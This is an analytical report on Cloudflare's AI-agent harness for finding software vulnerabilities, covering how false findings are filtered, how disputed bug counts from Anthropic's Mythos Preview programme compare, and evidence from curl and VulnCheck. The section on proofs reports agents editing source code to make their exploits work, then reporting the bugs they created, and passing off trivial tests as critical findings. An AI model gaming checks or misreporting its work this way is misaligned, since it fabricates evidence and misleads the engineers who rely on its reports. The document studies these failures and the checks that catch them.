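Bugs that appear in only some scans tend to differ from those that appear every time. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared models' repeated scans of small JavaScript programs with the output of a conventional scanner. Of the 158 model findings that the scanner also reported, 134 (85%) appeared in all five runs, compared with only 14% of the models' additional reports. Those additional reports probably included both real, subtle bugs and mistakes. Repeating a scan therefore finds more of the bugs that Cloudflare's single runs missed, but it also produces more mistakes for someone to remove.

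Cloudflare wrote that a team should think about building a harness once it is running an audit ten times and comparing the results by hand. The skill also had to start over after a crash or dropped connection, and a session confined to one repository could not trace how other programs used that repository's code.

Cloudflare solved the first of these by keeping the results outside the model. Every stage writes to a database as it goes, so a crash loses only the task in progress, and any stage can resume later without repeating earlier work. The company advises building this before running many agents in parallel. It also warns about a subtler failure, in which the model's provider returns an error message as ordinary text. The harness can mistake this for a finished task and record that an agent examined the code and found nothing, when none had examined it.

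Most of the remaining work was mechanical. Cloudflare turned each phase of the skill into a separate agent and added a program to assign the tasks. About six weeks after the first run of the skill, the system covered 128 repositories. It handles all the programming languages Cloudflare uses without language-specific adjustments.

### The wishlist and the unused scanner

Hunter agents often lack something they need, such as a particular operating system to test a suspected bug on. Cloudflare gave them a *wishlist* where they can record what is missing, in enough detail for the harness to repeat the task once a person has supplied the missing item. In one entry, a hunter asked for a FreeBSD virtual machine to confirm a proof of concept.

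By 18 June, the agents had written to the wishlist 25,472 times, or about 199 times per repository. Cloudflare said it was the most-used tool in the system. This heavy use can be seen as a success, since the agents reported obstacles they might otherwise have passed over. It also suggests that many of them could not finish their work as planned. Cloudflare did not say how many entries repeated the same request, or how many it had fulfilled.

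Cloudflare connected the harness to Semgrep, a static analyser, which searches source code for known patterns of error without running it. In a month, the hunters did not use Semgrep once. They read the code and ran it instead. Cloudflare advises against adding static analysis early.

That is sensible advice about what to build first, but the tool might still have found bugs even though the hunters neglected it. Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, tested both approaches on 108 vulnerabilities in 20 web applications. The static analyser Snyk Code found 89 of them, Anthropic's coding agent running the model Opus 5 found 85, and together they found 101. The analyser needed eight minutes for all 20 applications, while the AI systems tested alongside it took between 2.4 and 8.9 hours. All five researchers work for Snyk, which sells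 the analyser, and they had planted many of the vulnerabilities themselves with the help of AI, so the exact scores deserve some caution. But each tool found flaws that the other missed, and an analyser that takes minutes could run alongside the hunters whether or not they call it.

Galea Curmi and Wilde used static analysis differently, to map how the functions in a program call one another, and gave the model this map. Adding the map to their longer prompt helped only the weakest of four models. GPT-5.5 found slightly fewer vulnerabilities with the map than without it. Strong models may already work out most of the information in such a map, which would also explain why Cloudflare's hunters managed without Semgrep.

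### The case for interchangeable models

After reworking its own harnesses to suit Mythos Preview, Cloudflare advised others in June to make theirs independent of any particular model from the start, saying that the harness is the part that lasts.

One reason is that a model can become unavailable. On 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by switching both off for every customer. Its other models stayed available. Six days later, Cloudflare remarked that developers who had built tightly around one model had already learned what happens when it disappears. It didn't name the event, but it almost certainly meant this one. The government lifted the restriction at the end of the month, according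 to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) reproduced. Even a model that stays available can change, because providers sometimes adjust its settings without giving it a new version number.

Cloudflare's other reason is that different models find different bugs in the same code. There is good outside evidence for this. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of model and agent software twice each on the same code and confirmed 265 distinct vulnerabilities. The best combination found 160 of them, or 60%. Another 38 turned up with only one model. A team that used only the best combination would have missed 105 vulnerabilities, though it could have found some of those by running it more often. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that security companies have begun building harnesses that mix several models. Cloudflare also has a different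 model check the findings.

Cloudflare has since shown that the models can be swapped. According to Sanderson and colleagues, its service for customers uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber for reconnaissance, hunting and validation. But models behave differently. For instance, the share of tasks that hunters hand to siblings ranges from almost none to about a fifth, depending on the model. Galea Curmi and Wilde also found that the best combination of instructions and background information varied from model to model, so a harness that accepts any model may still need retuning for each one.

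It is an open question whether the harness is the part that lasts. *Cochise* (2026), which describes a harness for automated penetration testing (authorised attacks on a running system), asks whether such software is just a stopgap until models can plan long tasks by themselves. If so, work on it will soon lose its value. There is some support for this. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) cites earlier work by Dhakal and colleagues in which purpose-built systems scored 5 to 10 percentage points higher than plain coding agents using the same model, but stronger models narrowed the gap considerably.

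Cloudflare's harness probably contains both workarounds for the weaknesses of current models and parts that will remain useful. Instructions that keep a model from wandering may become unnecessary as models improve. A better model will still need somewhere to store results between runs, and access to the other repositories to tell who uses a faulty library.

The more the harness matters, the less of Cloudflare's results anyone can credit to Mythos Preview alone. Fort, of AISLE, goes further and argues that a company's lasting advantage comes almost entirely from the system rather than the model. Aspen Digital, a policy group, cites the security engineer Niels Provos, who used a harness with the public models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to replicate findings from models like Mythos. This is useful evidence that a harness can make up for a weaker model, although reproducing a known result is easier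 than finding it first.

Tal and colleagues found evidence both for and against Fort's claim. One harness they tested, DeepSec, selects files by simple pattern matching before any model starts work. For 52 of the 108 vulnerabilities, it selected none of the files involved, which limited what even an excellent model could find. But with the same harness and instructions, Opus 5 found 14 vulnerabilities that the smaller Sonnet 5 missed, and missed only 2 that Sonnet 5 found. Fort's claim is therefore too strong, because the model makes a clear difference. Cloudflare's observation that other models stopped short in the same harness supports this, although the size of the difference there is unknown.

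### Cost and running time

Cloudflare has not published what its scans cost, but it did say that nearly all of the money goes on Hunt. Each extra Gapfill pass costs about half as much as the first hunt, so two passes double the bill. Spending more on Gapfill is therefore the main way to increase coverage.

Costs vary widely between repositories, and Cloudflare sets a budget for each one. It caps the number of tasks and runs between 50 and 200 workers at a time. This lets Cloudflare spend more on repositories where the hunters keep finding things and stop early on the others.

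The full harness takes three to four hours to scan a typical repository of about 30,000 lines. Complex repositories take longer, and the longest run took just over 14 hours. Because scans take this long, Cloudflare uses the full harness for periodic sweeps of existing code and recommends smaller, cheaper harnesses for checking each new change. A plain coding agent would need at least 300 sessions to cover a typical repository, if Cloudflare's estimate of 100 useful lines per session holds at that size.

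The study by Galea Curmi and Wilde gives some idea of what such scans cost, though it used a simpler harness and did not include Mythos Preview. One scan of their codebase, which had about 150 files worth examining, cost around $108 with GPT-5.5, or $1.25 per confirmed vulnerability. GPT-5.6 Luna found more vulnerabilities, at 11 cents each. Cloudflare's scans with Mythos Preview probably cost much more, given the model's price and the number of hunters.

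## How false findings were filtered out

By 18 June 2026, Cloudflare's harness had produced 20,799 candidate findings. If an engineer needed 15 minutes to judge each one (a figure invented for illustration), reviewing them all would take about two and a half years of full-time work. Much of Cloudflare's system therefore exists to remove findings before anyone has to read them.

### Why models report bugs that aren't there

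Cloudflare wrote in May that a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any. Similarly, three models in AISLE's test kept reporting a flaw in the FreeBSD function after it had been repaired. After spending a month using AI agents to find and filter flaws in security libraries, compilers and other targets, Agarwal argued in *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) that language models are optimised to be plausible rather than correct. A list of likely-looking bugs is usually a more plausible answer to a request for bugs than an empty list.

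Models also hedge. A good human researcher says how confident they are, but Cloudflare's models tended to write that something was "possibly" or "potentially" a problem, and these hedged findings vastly outnumbered the solid ones. If a report says that a long name could overflow the memory unless something shortens it first, an engineer still has to find out whether anything does. Cloudflare called hedging a reasonable bias for exploring code but a ruinous one for a triage queue, where dismissing each speculative finding takes human attention and tokens.

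The maintainers of curl had the same problem with reports from strangers. They stopped paying for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share confirmed as real below 5%. Careful writing used to suggest careful analysis, but *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) observes that the bottleneck is now telling whether a well-structured report describes a real flaw. AI reports can be much more accurate than those curl received. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the published evidence on AI vulnerability research, gives confirmed shares from about 5% at curl in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL.

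Cloudflare named the programming language as the other main source of noise. It consistently saw more false positives in projects written in languages such as C and C++. This makes sense, because in C the model must check the surrounding code to rule out memory errors that Rust would prevent.

Cloudflare gave no figures by language, and outside evidence doesn't clearly support a general rule that memory-safe code produces fewer false findings. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven detection tools, some of which use AI, on open-source projects. Of the 6,442 warnings they sampled, 5,896 were false. The lowest share of false warnings was 9% for C and C++ and 32% for Java, which is memory-safe. The tools and kinds of flaw differed between the languages, so this doesn't refute Cloudflare, but it shows that memory-safe code can also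 produce many false warnings.

Cloudflare also adds noise on purpose by tuning its hunters to over-report, because later stages can remove a false finding but cannot recover a bug that no hunter reported. It particularly wants to keep minor flaws that could be part of an exploit chain.

Cloudflare said that despite this tuning, Mythos Preview's findings were noticeably easier to judge. They had fewer hedges and clearer steps for reproducing the bug, so engineers needed less work to decide whether to fix or dismiss them. Cloudflare published no numbers for this, and the claim is more about effort than accuracy. A confidently worded false finding can take longer to dismiss than a hedged one, unless it comes with a proof that someone can run.

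### Proofs that prove nothing

Cloudflare reported in June that its agents often got their runnable proofs to work by editing the source code, then reported the bugs they had just created. In the web form example, an agent might delete the line that cuts names to 50 characters and then demonstrate the overflow. Cloudflare now requires every confirmed finding to include a test that runs against the unmodified code.

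That rule doesn't stop a test that would pass anyway. In Cloudflare's example, a test showed that a function for running commands runs commands, and the agent reported this as a critical vulnerability. Requiring a patch with each finding helps, because the automated fixer later checks that the test fails before the patch and passes after it, which rules out tests that give the same result whatever the code does.

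Agents also produced exploits that ran but were based on a meaningless threat model (an account of who the attacker is and what they can already do). In some reports, the supposed attack was, in effect, a user with permission to write to a database writing to it. Hunters must now name the attacker and either the boundary the attack crosses or the assumption it breaks before they can file a report. The report format enforces this by putting those fields first.

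Ordinary code, with no model involved, then checks that the files and paths named in the finding exist and that the patch and test are valid code. These checks take little compute and catch invented references, but they can't show whether the finding is right.

Other researchers have found false proofs that these rules might miss. *Mjolnir* also rejects tests that replace the code being tested with a stand-in, because such tests show only how the stand-in behaves. In one of Agarwal's cases, a proof of concept for wolfSSL detected a value that the test had computed, not a leak from the library. The test had not changed the library's code, so Cloudflare's rule about original code would not have caught the mistake.

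Such failures can be common. In *PoC-Gym*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) asked models to write proofs of concept for 20 known vulnerabilities in Java programs. In 116 of 338 runs, the proof ran and gave the expected sign of success, but only 65 of those 116 proofs had reached the vulnerable code. The researchers could check this because they knew where each flaw was, which Cloudflare does not know when it looks for new ones.

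Cloudflare wrote that it treats a finding without a working proof as fake, but its counts include a category for plausible findings that someone must reproduce by hand. Keeping that category is sensible because the agent may have lacked the right machine for its proof, as the wishlist entries show. *Mjolnir* likewise keeps such findings open as unverified unless the failed attempt shows that an attacker could not exploit them.

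### Using one model to check another

Findings that pass the mechanical checks go to a validator, an agent that re-reads the code and tries to disprove the claim. The validator cannot file findings of its own. Cloudflare said that a hunter reviewing its own work will confidently approve everything, and found that deliberately making two agents disagree worked far better than telling one agent to be careful.

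Some evidence supports telling the validator to attack the claim instead of weighing it. Agarwal cites work by Jain and colleagues in which model judges accepted 96% of valid answers but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that the report's wording can also mislead a judge. Agarwal therefore gave some reviewers only the claim, without the reasoning behind it.

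Models can also be too harsh when they review their own work. Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model re-check its findings in a separate session. The models rejected 1,232 reports, but a later review classified 680 of these as true. Some of these rejections did no harm because the model had kept another report of the same bug. After the researchers merged duplicates within each run, the models had kept 3,979 confirmed findings and lost 455, or about 10% of the total.

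In May, Cloudflare advised giving the validator a different model as well as a different prompt. By June, its harness ran on a single model, and the next system, which handles triage, used a different one. Cloudflare called the second model an unbiased third party with different training. That description is too strong, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three leading models from different companies which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no tendency to err together and 1 means identical errors. If two models were each wrong 8% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.64% of cases (0.08 × 0.08). With a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong in about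 4.8% of cases, so the second model would repeat around 60% of the first one's mistakes.

Choosing another company's model as the judge may help only a little. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with one another. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models (which anyone can download), but the small models made many more mistakes. None of this research tested vulnerability reports, which a judge can also check against the code.

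Agarwal's project offers more direct evidence. Its agents rejected about 135 of roughly 171 candidates, and a reviewer from a different model family accounted for about five of those rejections. The reviewer came last, after the easy cases had been removed, so the false findings it caught had passed every earlier check. The second model was useful, but it did a small part of the filtering.

Adding reviewers did not always catch false findings. In the project's most serious mistake, ten agents, including a senior one appointed as arbiter, unanimously and wrongly confirmed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that would have helped an attacker decrypt messages. All ten made the same false assumption about how the library responds to altered messages. A new agent then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases, which showed that the flaw did not exist. This is a single case, but it supports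 Cloudflare's decision to require tests that run.

Agents can also agree to reject a real flaw. Agarwal's reviewer agents unanimously dismissed one in the colour-management library lcms2 because triggering it seemed to need a 174-megabyte file. After a human intervened, another agent found a way to trigger it with less than 5 kilobytes, and the flaw received a CVE number.

*Mjolnir* measured both the false findings that passed its review and the real bugs that its review dismissed. When it used Gemini 3.8 Flash, experts who did not know which tool had produced each finding confirmed all 24 of its findings on one firmware component. They confirmed between 67% and 79% of the findings from four single-agent systems using the same model. But in a separate test on known bugs, *Mjolnir*'s reviewers wrongly dismissed 8 of the 18 that its searching agents had found. Engineers who see only a filter's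 output can therefore find no errors in it even when the filter has discarded almost half of the real bugs.

Some studies report much better filtering. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), agents cut the false positive rate of a conventional scanner's alerts from 98.3% to 6.3% on a benchmark. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that the best techniques removed 94–98% of false alarms at the Chinese technology company Tencent. In both studies, the alerts came from fixed rules. Cloudflare has to filter claims that a model wrote, which is harder because the judge may share the hunter's mistaken assumptions.

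### Duplicates and flaws that don't matter in production

After validation, the harness turns each finding into a structured report and submits it to the triage system. In May an agent wrote these reports, but by June a simple script did. The fixed format lets other programs search and compare findings.

Many findings describe the same bug. Two hunters may report the missing length check from different places, or a later scan may find it again. Comparing every pair of findings quickly becomes impractical. The triage system held 13,841 findings in June, which makes nearly 96 million pairs.

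Cloudflare first uses ordinary code to narrow down which findings might be duplicates. An index lists which findings mention a given file, function, trust boundary or rare term. This gives each finding a short list of possible matches, and an agent decides whether a single fix would resolve several of them. The agent also checks Cloudflare's issue tracker for existing tickets. If a later scan finds a known bug again, the system reopens the old record instead of creating a new one.

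If the agent wrongly merges two different bugs, engineers may fix one and close both. If it misses a duplicate, the totals are too high. This happened in Anthropic's own programme for open-source software. Three of the totals on its public dashboard fell between October and November, mainly because many findings Anthropic had reported to maintainers turned out to be duplicates (Anthropic, 2026).

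The next agent judges whether a flaw matters in the running service. The Trace stage has already followed the code to see whether an outsider's input can reach the flaw. The judging agent then searches Cloudflare's configuration, internal wiki, tickets and change history for information that isn't in the code. It also checks that the flaw still exists in the newest version and identifies which team owns the code. Suppose the public sign-up page from the earlier example passes long names to the faulty library, but Cloudflare has switched the page off. The flaw is real, but nobody can exploit it until Cloudflare switches the page back on.

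This lets Cloudflare set priorities by actual exposure instead of a standard severity score. A second look is useful because models tend to rate severity too high. In Agarwal's project, reviewers lowered the score in eight of nine cases, and maintainers told Galea Curmi and Wilde that their models' ratings were usually too high.

The judgement can also be wrong, for example if the wiki is out of date. Cloudflare over-reports minor flaws because an attacker might combine them, but its triage mostly judges findings one at a time, so the flaws it sets aside as low-risk could include some that are dangerous in combination. Cloudflare says it returns some of these to the system "where appropriate", but doesn't explain how it chooses them.

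### What the June counts measure

Cloudflare published the totals for everything the system had processed up to 18 June:

| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates from the harness | 20,799 |
| Survived validation | 12,057 |
| In the triage system after another harness added its findings | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Set aside as misattributed or low-risk | 1,154 |
| Left for engineering teams | 7,245 |

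About 58% of the raw candidates passed validation. The other 8,742 included duplicates, findings that needed manual reproduction and findings that Cloudflare sent elsewhere, so not all of them were false. Validators rejected only 11%, or about 2,300 findings if that percentage applies to the lifetime total.

The rejection rate had earlier been 40%, and only 35% of candidates survived. Cloudflare credits the improvement to better background information from Recon. This is plausible, because a hunter given information about which inputs a program already checks should make fewer mistaken claims. But a more lenient validator or a change of model could also have lowered the rejection rate, and Cloudflare published nothing that would separate these explanations. Some candidates that would previously have been rejected may also have moved into the group that was neither rejected nor passed, which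 grew from 25% to 31% of the total if each pair of percentages describes the same set of findings.

Duplicates account for much of the later reduction. They made up 39% of the findings in the triage system, while misattributed and low-risk findings made up 8%. Repeated scans produce many of these duplicates. In Cloudflare's example of a single pass over a typical repository, 100 raw candidates become 80 distinct bugs, a 20% reduction, compared with roughly 65% for the lifetime totals. The lifetime figure therefore shouldn't be read as the share of the hunters' reports that were false.

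Like the other figures in the June post, these counts don't measure Mythos Preview alone, and the 13,841 findings include 1,784 from another harness. The 7,245 findings left at the end aren't limited to vulnerabilities that an outsider can exploit. Cloudflare's definition of findings sent to teams also includes configuration errors and risks in third-party software it depends on.

Surviving the filter also doesn't prove that a finding is real. Cloudflare did not publish the most useful figure, the share of the 7,245 findings that engineers confirmed after investigating. (The next section considers what Anthropic said about Cloudflare's false positive rate.) In the study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, between 5.5% and 34.5% of security findings were still false or unconfirmed after the models had filtered their own work. The same range would mean about 400 to 2,500 false or unconfirmed findings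 at Cloudflare. Cloudflare's checks are more thorough, so the true number may well be lower.

Cloudflare mainly measures success by how few unconfirmed findings reach people, but a filter can do well on that measure by rejecting real bugs too. The company declines to estimate how many real bugs its system misses, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a codebase. It could still measure how often its validators reject real bugs, as *Mjolnir* did, by giving them old versions of its code along with reports of bugs it has since fixed.

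## How many real vulnerabilities were found, and how far this can be checked

Cloudflare's post of 18 May gave no count of the bugs Mythos Preview had found. Four days later, Anthropic wrote in its first update on Project Glasswing that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs across its "critical-path systems", 400 of them high or critical severity. Anthropic added that Cloudflare's team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers.

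### What the 2,000 figure leaves out

Neither company published the model's false positive rate or the human rate it was compared with. If Cloudflare's usual testers are wrong in 40% of their reports, a model that is wrong in 35% does better than they do, but doing better than testers who are wrong in only 5% would be remarkable. The harness also removes many false findings before an engineer sees them, so a rate measured after that filtering would reflect the validators as much as the model.

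Anthropic did not say who or what rated 400 of the bugs as serious. The rating could have come from the model, Cloudflare's engineers or a standard scoring formula, and these often give different ratings. Anthropic also called Cloudflare's findings "bugs" but those of its partners as a group "vulnerabilities". This may just be loose wording, but the difference could matter because many real bugs are of no use to an attacker.

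Cloudflare has not published a list of the 2,000 bugs or a breakdown by repository, programming language or kind of flaw. The CVE catalogue is unlikely to provide either, because it mostly covers software that other people install. Most flaws in code that runs only on Cloudflare's machines will never receive a CVE number.

Cloudflare's share of the programme's results is unclear. Anthropic opens its update by crediting "we and our approximately 50 partners" with more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, but later credits the partners alone. If the partners found them all, Cloudflare's 400 are about 4% of the total. If the total includes the 6,202 that Anthropic counted in open-source software, the partners found perhaps 4,000, and Cloudflare's share is about 10%. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, added to the confusion in June by counting Anthropic's reports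 to open-source projects as part of the 10,000.

Cloudflare had passed 7,245 findings to its engineers by 18 June. This total includes work other than Mythos Preview's and findings other than vulnerabilities, and it came from up to 145 repositories instead of "more than fifty", so it doesn't show that the earlier count of 2,000 more than tripled in a month. The 2,000 may be a subset of the 7,245, or Cloudflare may have counted the 2,000 by different rules.

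Cloudflare wrote in June that its findings did not represent unpatched vulnerabilities in its live systems. It also wrote that its security teams were still working through the reports and applying fixes. Both statements can be true if nobody could exploit the unfixed flaws in the running service, but Cloudflare did not say so.

### Anthropic's open-source scan as an indirect check

Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects and published much more about the results. By 22 May, the model had reported 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical.

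From this, Anthropic estimated that the scan had already found nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities (62.4% of 6,202). The estimate assumes that the assessed findings resemble the rest. Anthropic did not explain how it chose the assessed findings. If the firms started with the most convincing findings, the true number is lower.

By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the roughly 530 bugs that Anthropic had reported to them and rated high or critical. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number: most of the reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get to fix a bug, some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it, and many had more reports than they could handle. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

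Anthropic (2026) keeps running totals on a public dashboard that covers all severities and includes findings from its other Claude models. A message on an Openwall (2026) mailing list preserves some of the totals from the dashboard's first version.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
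| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The patched share of reported bugs doubled, from 6% to 12%, but it is still low. By November, the 90 days had run out for everything Anthropic reported before 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, maintainers would have fixed only about 39% of them. Anthropic's first reason therefore no longer explains most of the gap, although unannounced fixes and reports that Anthropic later withdrew may account for some of it.

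By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them real. That rate is encouraging, but it doesn't cover most of the reports maintainers received. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports (63%) without the firms' check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything. The firms' work is slow, and Anthropic said in October that it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

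The dashboard also defines real findings broadly. It includes bugs that somebody had already reported, and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix because they affect rarely reachable code or fall outside the project's threat model. Anthropic acknowledges this and calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact. Cloudflare's false positive rate could similarly look low even when engineers gain little from the reports, if the company counts harmless bugs in unreachable code as true positives.

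### VulnCheck's audit of the ledger

Besides the dashboard, Anthropic publishes a ledger with one entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, has compared the two several times. VulnCheck sells data that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities matter, so it has a commercial interest in showing that many don't. But anyone can check its figures against Anthropic's pages.

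In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at the findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated for severity. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way.

Part of this gap arises because Anthropic prioritises reporting the findings that Claude rated high or critical, which made up only 27% of all its findings in May. This also selects for findings that Claude has overrated, so the gap exaggerates how far off its ratings are in general. However, people quote the high ratings, and the outside firms had likewise confirmed only 62.4% of those in May. If Mythos Preview rated Cloudflare's bugs and was wrong equally often, about 250 of the 400 would still count as serious. Cloudflare's engineers may have already corrected the ratings, in which case the 400 needs no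 such reduction.

Garrity also found totals that did not agree. The dashboard showed 421 patched findings, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. The ledger included 82 CVE numbers, while Anthropic's separate list of CVEs had 70. He wondered whether an AI had helped to compile the records without enough review. The CVE list may be shorter because Anthropic adds a number only after the authority that assigned it has published the record. Nothing Anthropic has published clearly explains the difference between 421 and 202.

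Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that the ledger now listed 217 findings as fixed, only 15 more than in September, while the number of suspected vulnerabilities had grown by nearly 12,000. Garrity wrote that this looked like "a staggering failure".

That conclusion relies on the weaker of two counts. Over roughly the same period, the dashboard's number of patched findings rose by 208, from 421 to 629. VulnCheck had tracked 442 CVEs it could attribute to Anthropic, about twice the 217 fixes in the ledger. The ledger's "fixed" label is probably incomplete, and 217 is a poor estimate of how many vulnerabilities maintainers have fixed. Outsiders can't confirm the 629 either, because Anthropic does not yet identify most of the findings behind it. Poireault asked the company about VulnCheck's criticism but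 had received no answer by publication.

In Anthropic's ledger, a "duplicate" is a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own. Duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,650, over a fifth of the ledger, which shows that Anthropic had counted many bugs more than once. VulnCheck also misread these duplicates when Garrity took them as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the bugs while Anthropic's reports waited. This does happen, and in September he had found 18 bugs that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them. Cloudflare's harness produces many duplicates too, and nobody has said whether the company merged them before arriving at 2,000.

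Garrity questioned how the share of real findings could rise to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals increased. Both could happen because Anthropic's definition counts duplicates as real. But this also means that a scan that reported one real bug a hundred times would score 100%.

### What curl's maintainers found

Mythos Preview's scan of curl, the file-transfer program, is much easier to check than Cloudflare's test, because curl's maintainers published the report and their verdicts. Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, says a Linux Foundation project offered him access to the model. When he still didn't have it weeks later, someone who already had access ran the scan for him.

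The report arrived on 6 May. It covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one of the five was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the team considered the fifth an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among those.

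Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier AI tools had. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, though he acknowledged that they had run first and found the easier bugs. He also thinks that AI tools in general find security flaws much better than traditional code analysers do.

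Stenberg did not know how much computing the scan used, and a reader of his post suggested that more runs or better prompts might have found more. That is plausible, given how much repeated scans added at Cloudflare.

A second batch of findings came in November from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects at their maintainers' request and leaves them to judge the results. It sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, rating one medium and the rest low. According to Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team reached these verdicts:

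| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. VulnCheck's numbers differ because it cited curl's verdicts before the team had finished. Stenberg did not know which model the service uses, so these results can't be attributed to Mythos Preview.

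The curl results help explain how Anthropic and its critics can describe the same findings so differently. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified something that needed fixing, close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. Only 5 (11%) identified a vulnerability by the maintainers' standards. Stenberg said the reports were high quality but used the word "vulnerability" far too readily. Both percentages partly reflect curl itself, which has been audited unusually often and had recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities.

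Nearly all of Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs could likewise be real, with only a few hundred useful to an attacker. The proportion useful to an attacker could also be much higher. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 Firefox bugs it fixed as high severity, and Cloudflare's code had presumably received less outside scrutiny than curl's. Cloudflare's engineers know the proportion but have published only the totals.

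### Bugs that the scans missed

A false positive rate doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities a scan misses. Cloudflare doesn't estimate that number, but it reports that repeated scans still find new bugs, so its code contained more than the 2,000 bugs found.

Cloudflare could roughly estimate the total number of real bugs with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose two independent scans each find 100 real bugs, and 50 of these are the same. Each scan found half of the other's bugs, which suggests that each finds about half of all the bugs, so there are about 200 in total. The true number would probably be higher, because some bugs are hard for every scan to find. Cloudflare keeps the results of every run, so it has much of the data it would need.

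The evidence that Mythos Preview missed a vulnerability is firmer for curl. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that people looking for further flaws after the Mythos scan found 18, four of medium severity and the rest low. One dated from March 2001, so it was almost certainly in the code Mythos Preview examined. That flaw let programs that use curl's library keep using an open connection after the security certificate settings had changed.

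The Mythos report had listed connection reuse among the areas it covered. An agent can evidently examine the right part of a program and still miss a vulnerability there. This is a problem for Cloudflare too, because its harness directs its agents to new areas partly based on a record of what they have already covered.

Stenberg later moved up a curl release to fix one high-severity flaw and 21 less serious ones. The high-severity flaw may have entered the code after the May scan. If it was already there, missing it was a bigger failure.

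There is little public evidence about Cloudflare's own systems. In June, Cloudflare described a bug that had existed for years in hyper, an open-source library that its image service uses to send data. The library sometimes closed a connection too early. In one case, only about 200 kilobytes of a 3.3-megabyte image arrived, with a message that the request had succeeded. Customers started to report the bug in December 2025, months before the Mythos test, and Cloudflare described it as a fault that cut images short, not as something an attacker could use. The bug is therefore weak evidence that the model missed a vulnerability, and Cloudflare has not said whether it scanned hyper.

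The bug illustrates what a scan like Cloudflare's might struggle with. It appeared only under the precise timing of the live service. Cloudflare's engineers could not reproduce it on their own machines, and recording the program's activity in more detail caused a slight delay that made the bug disappear. A hunter agent might suspect the bug after reading the faulty line, but would have trouble proving it in a scratch directory.

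Outside researchers found a different kind of weakness in Workers, the service that runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's network. eSecurity Planet's *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker* describes how they obtained a token, data that can prove a user's identity, from another program on the same machine. Their attack relied on traces that processors leave when they work ahead and then discard the result. Cloudflare runs many customers' programs in one process to save time and memory, and it had acknowledged that data could leak between them. The weakness comes from the processor and a known design trade-off, so a search for mistakes in source code would probably not report it. It is also unknown whether the scans covered this code.

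### The dispute over withheld details

In June, besides doubting the model's lead, Schneier wrote on his blog, Schneier on Security, that something about Anthropic's data seemed "fishy". He said it was a big problem for the company to withhold the details and just say "trust us".

Anthropic had answered in its May update, citing the convention of waiting for patches and promising to say much more once they were widely deployed. Schneier wrote 17 days later, when many maintainers still had most of their 90 days left.

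Cloudflare could publish some of the missing information without helping anyone attack its systems: its false positive rate, the human rate it used for comparison, and who rated the 400 serious bugs. The case for withholding these details was weak from the start, and more than six months have passed since the update.

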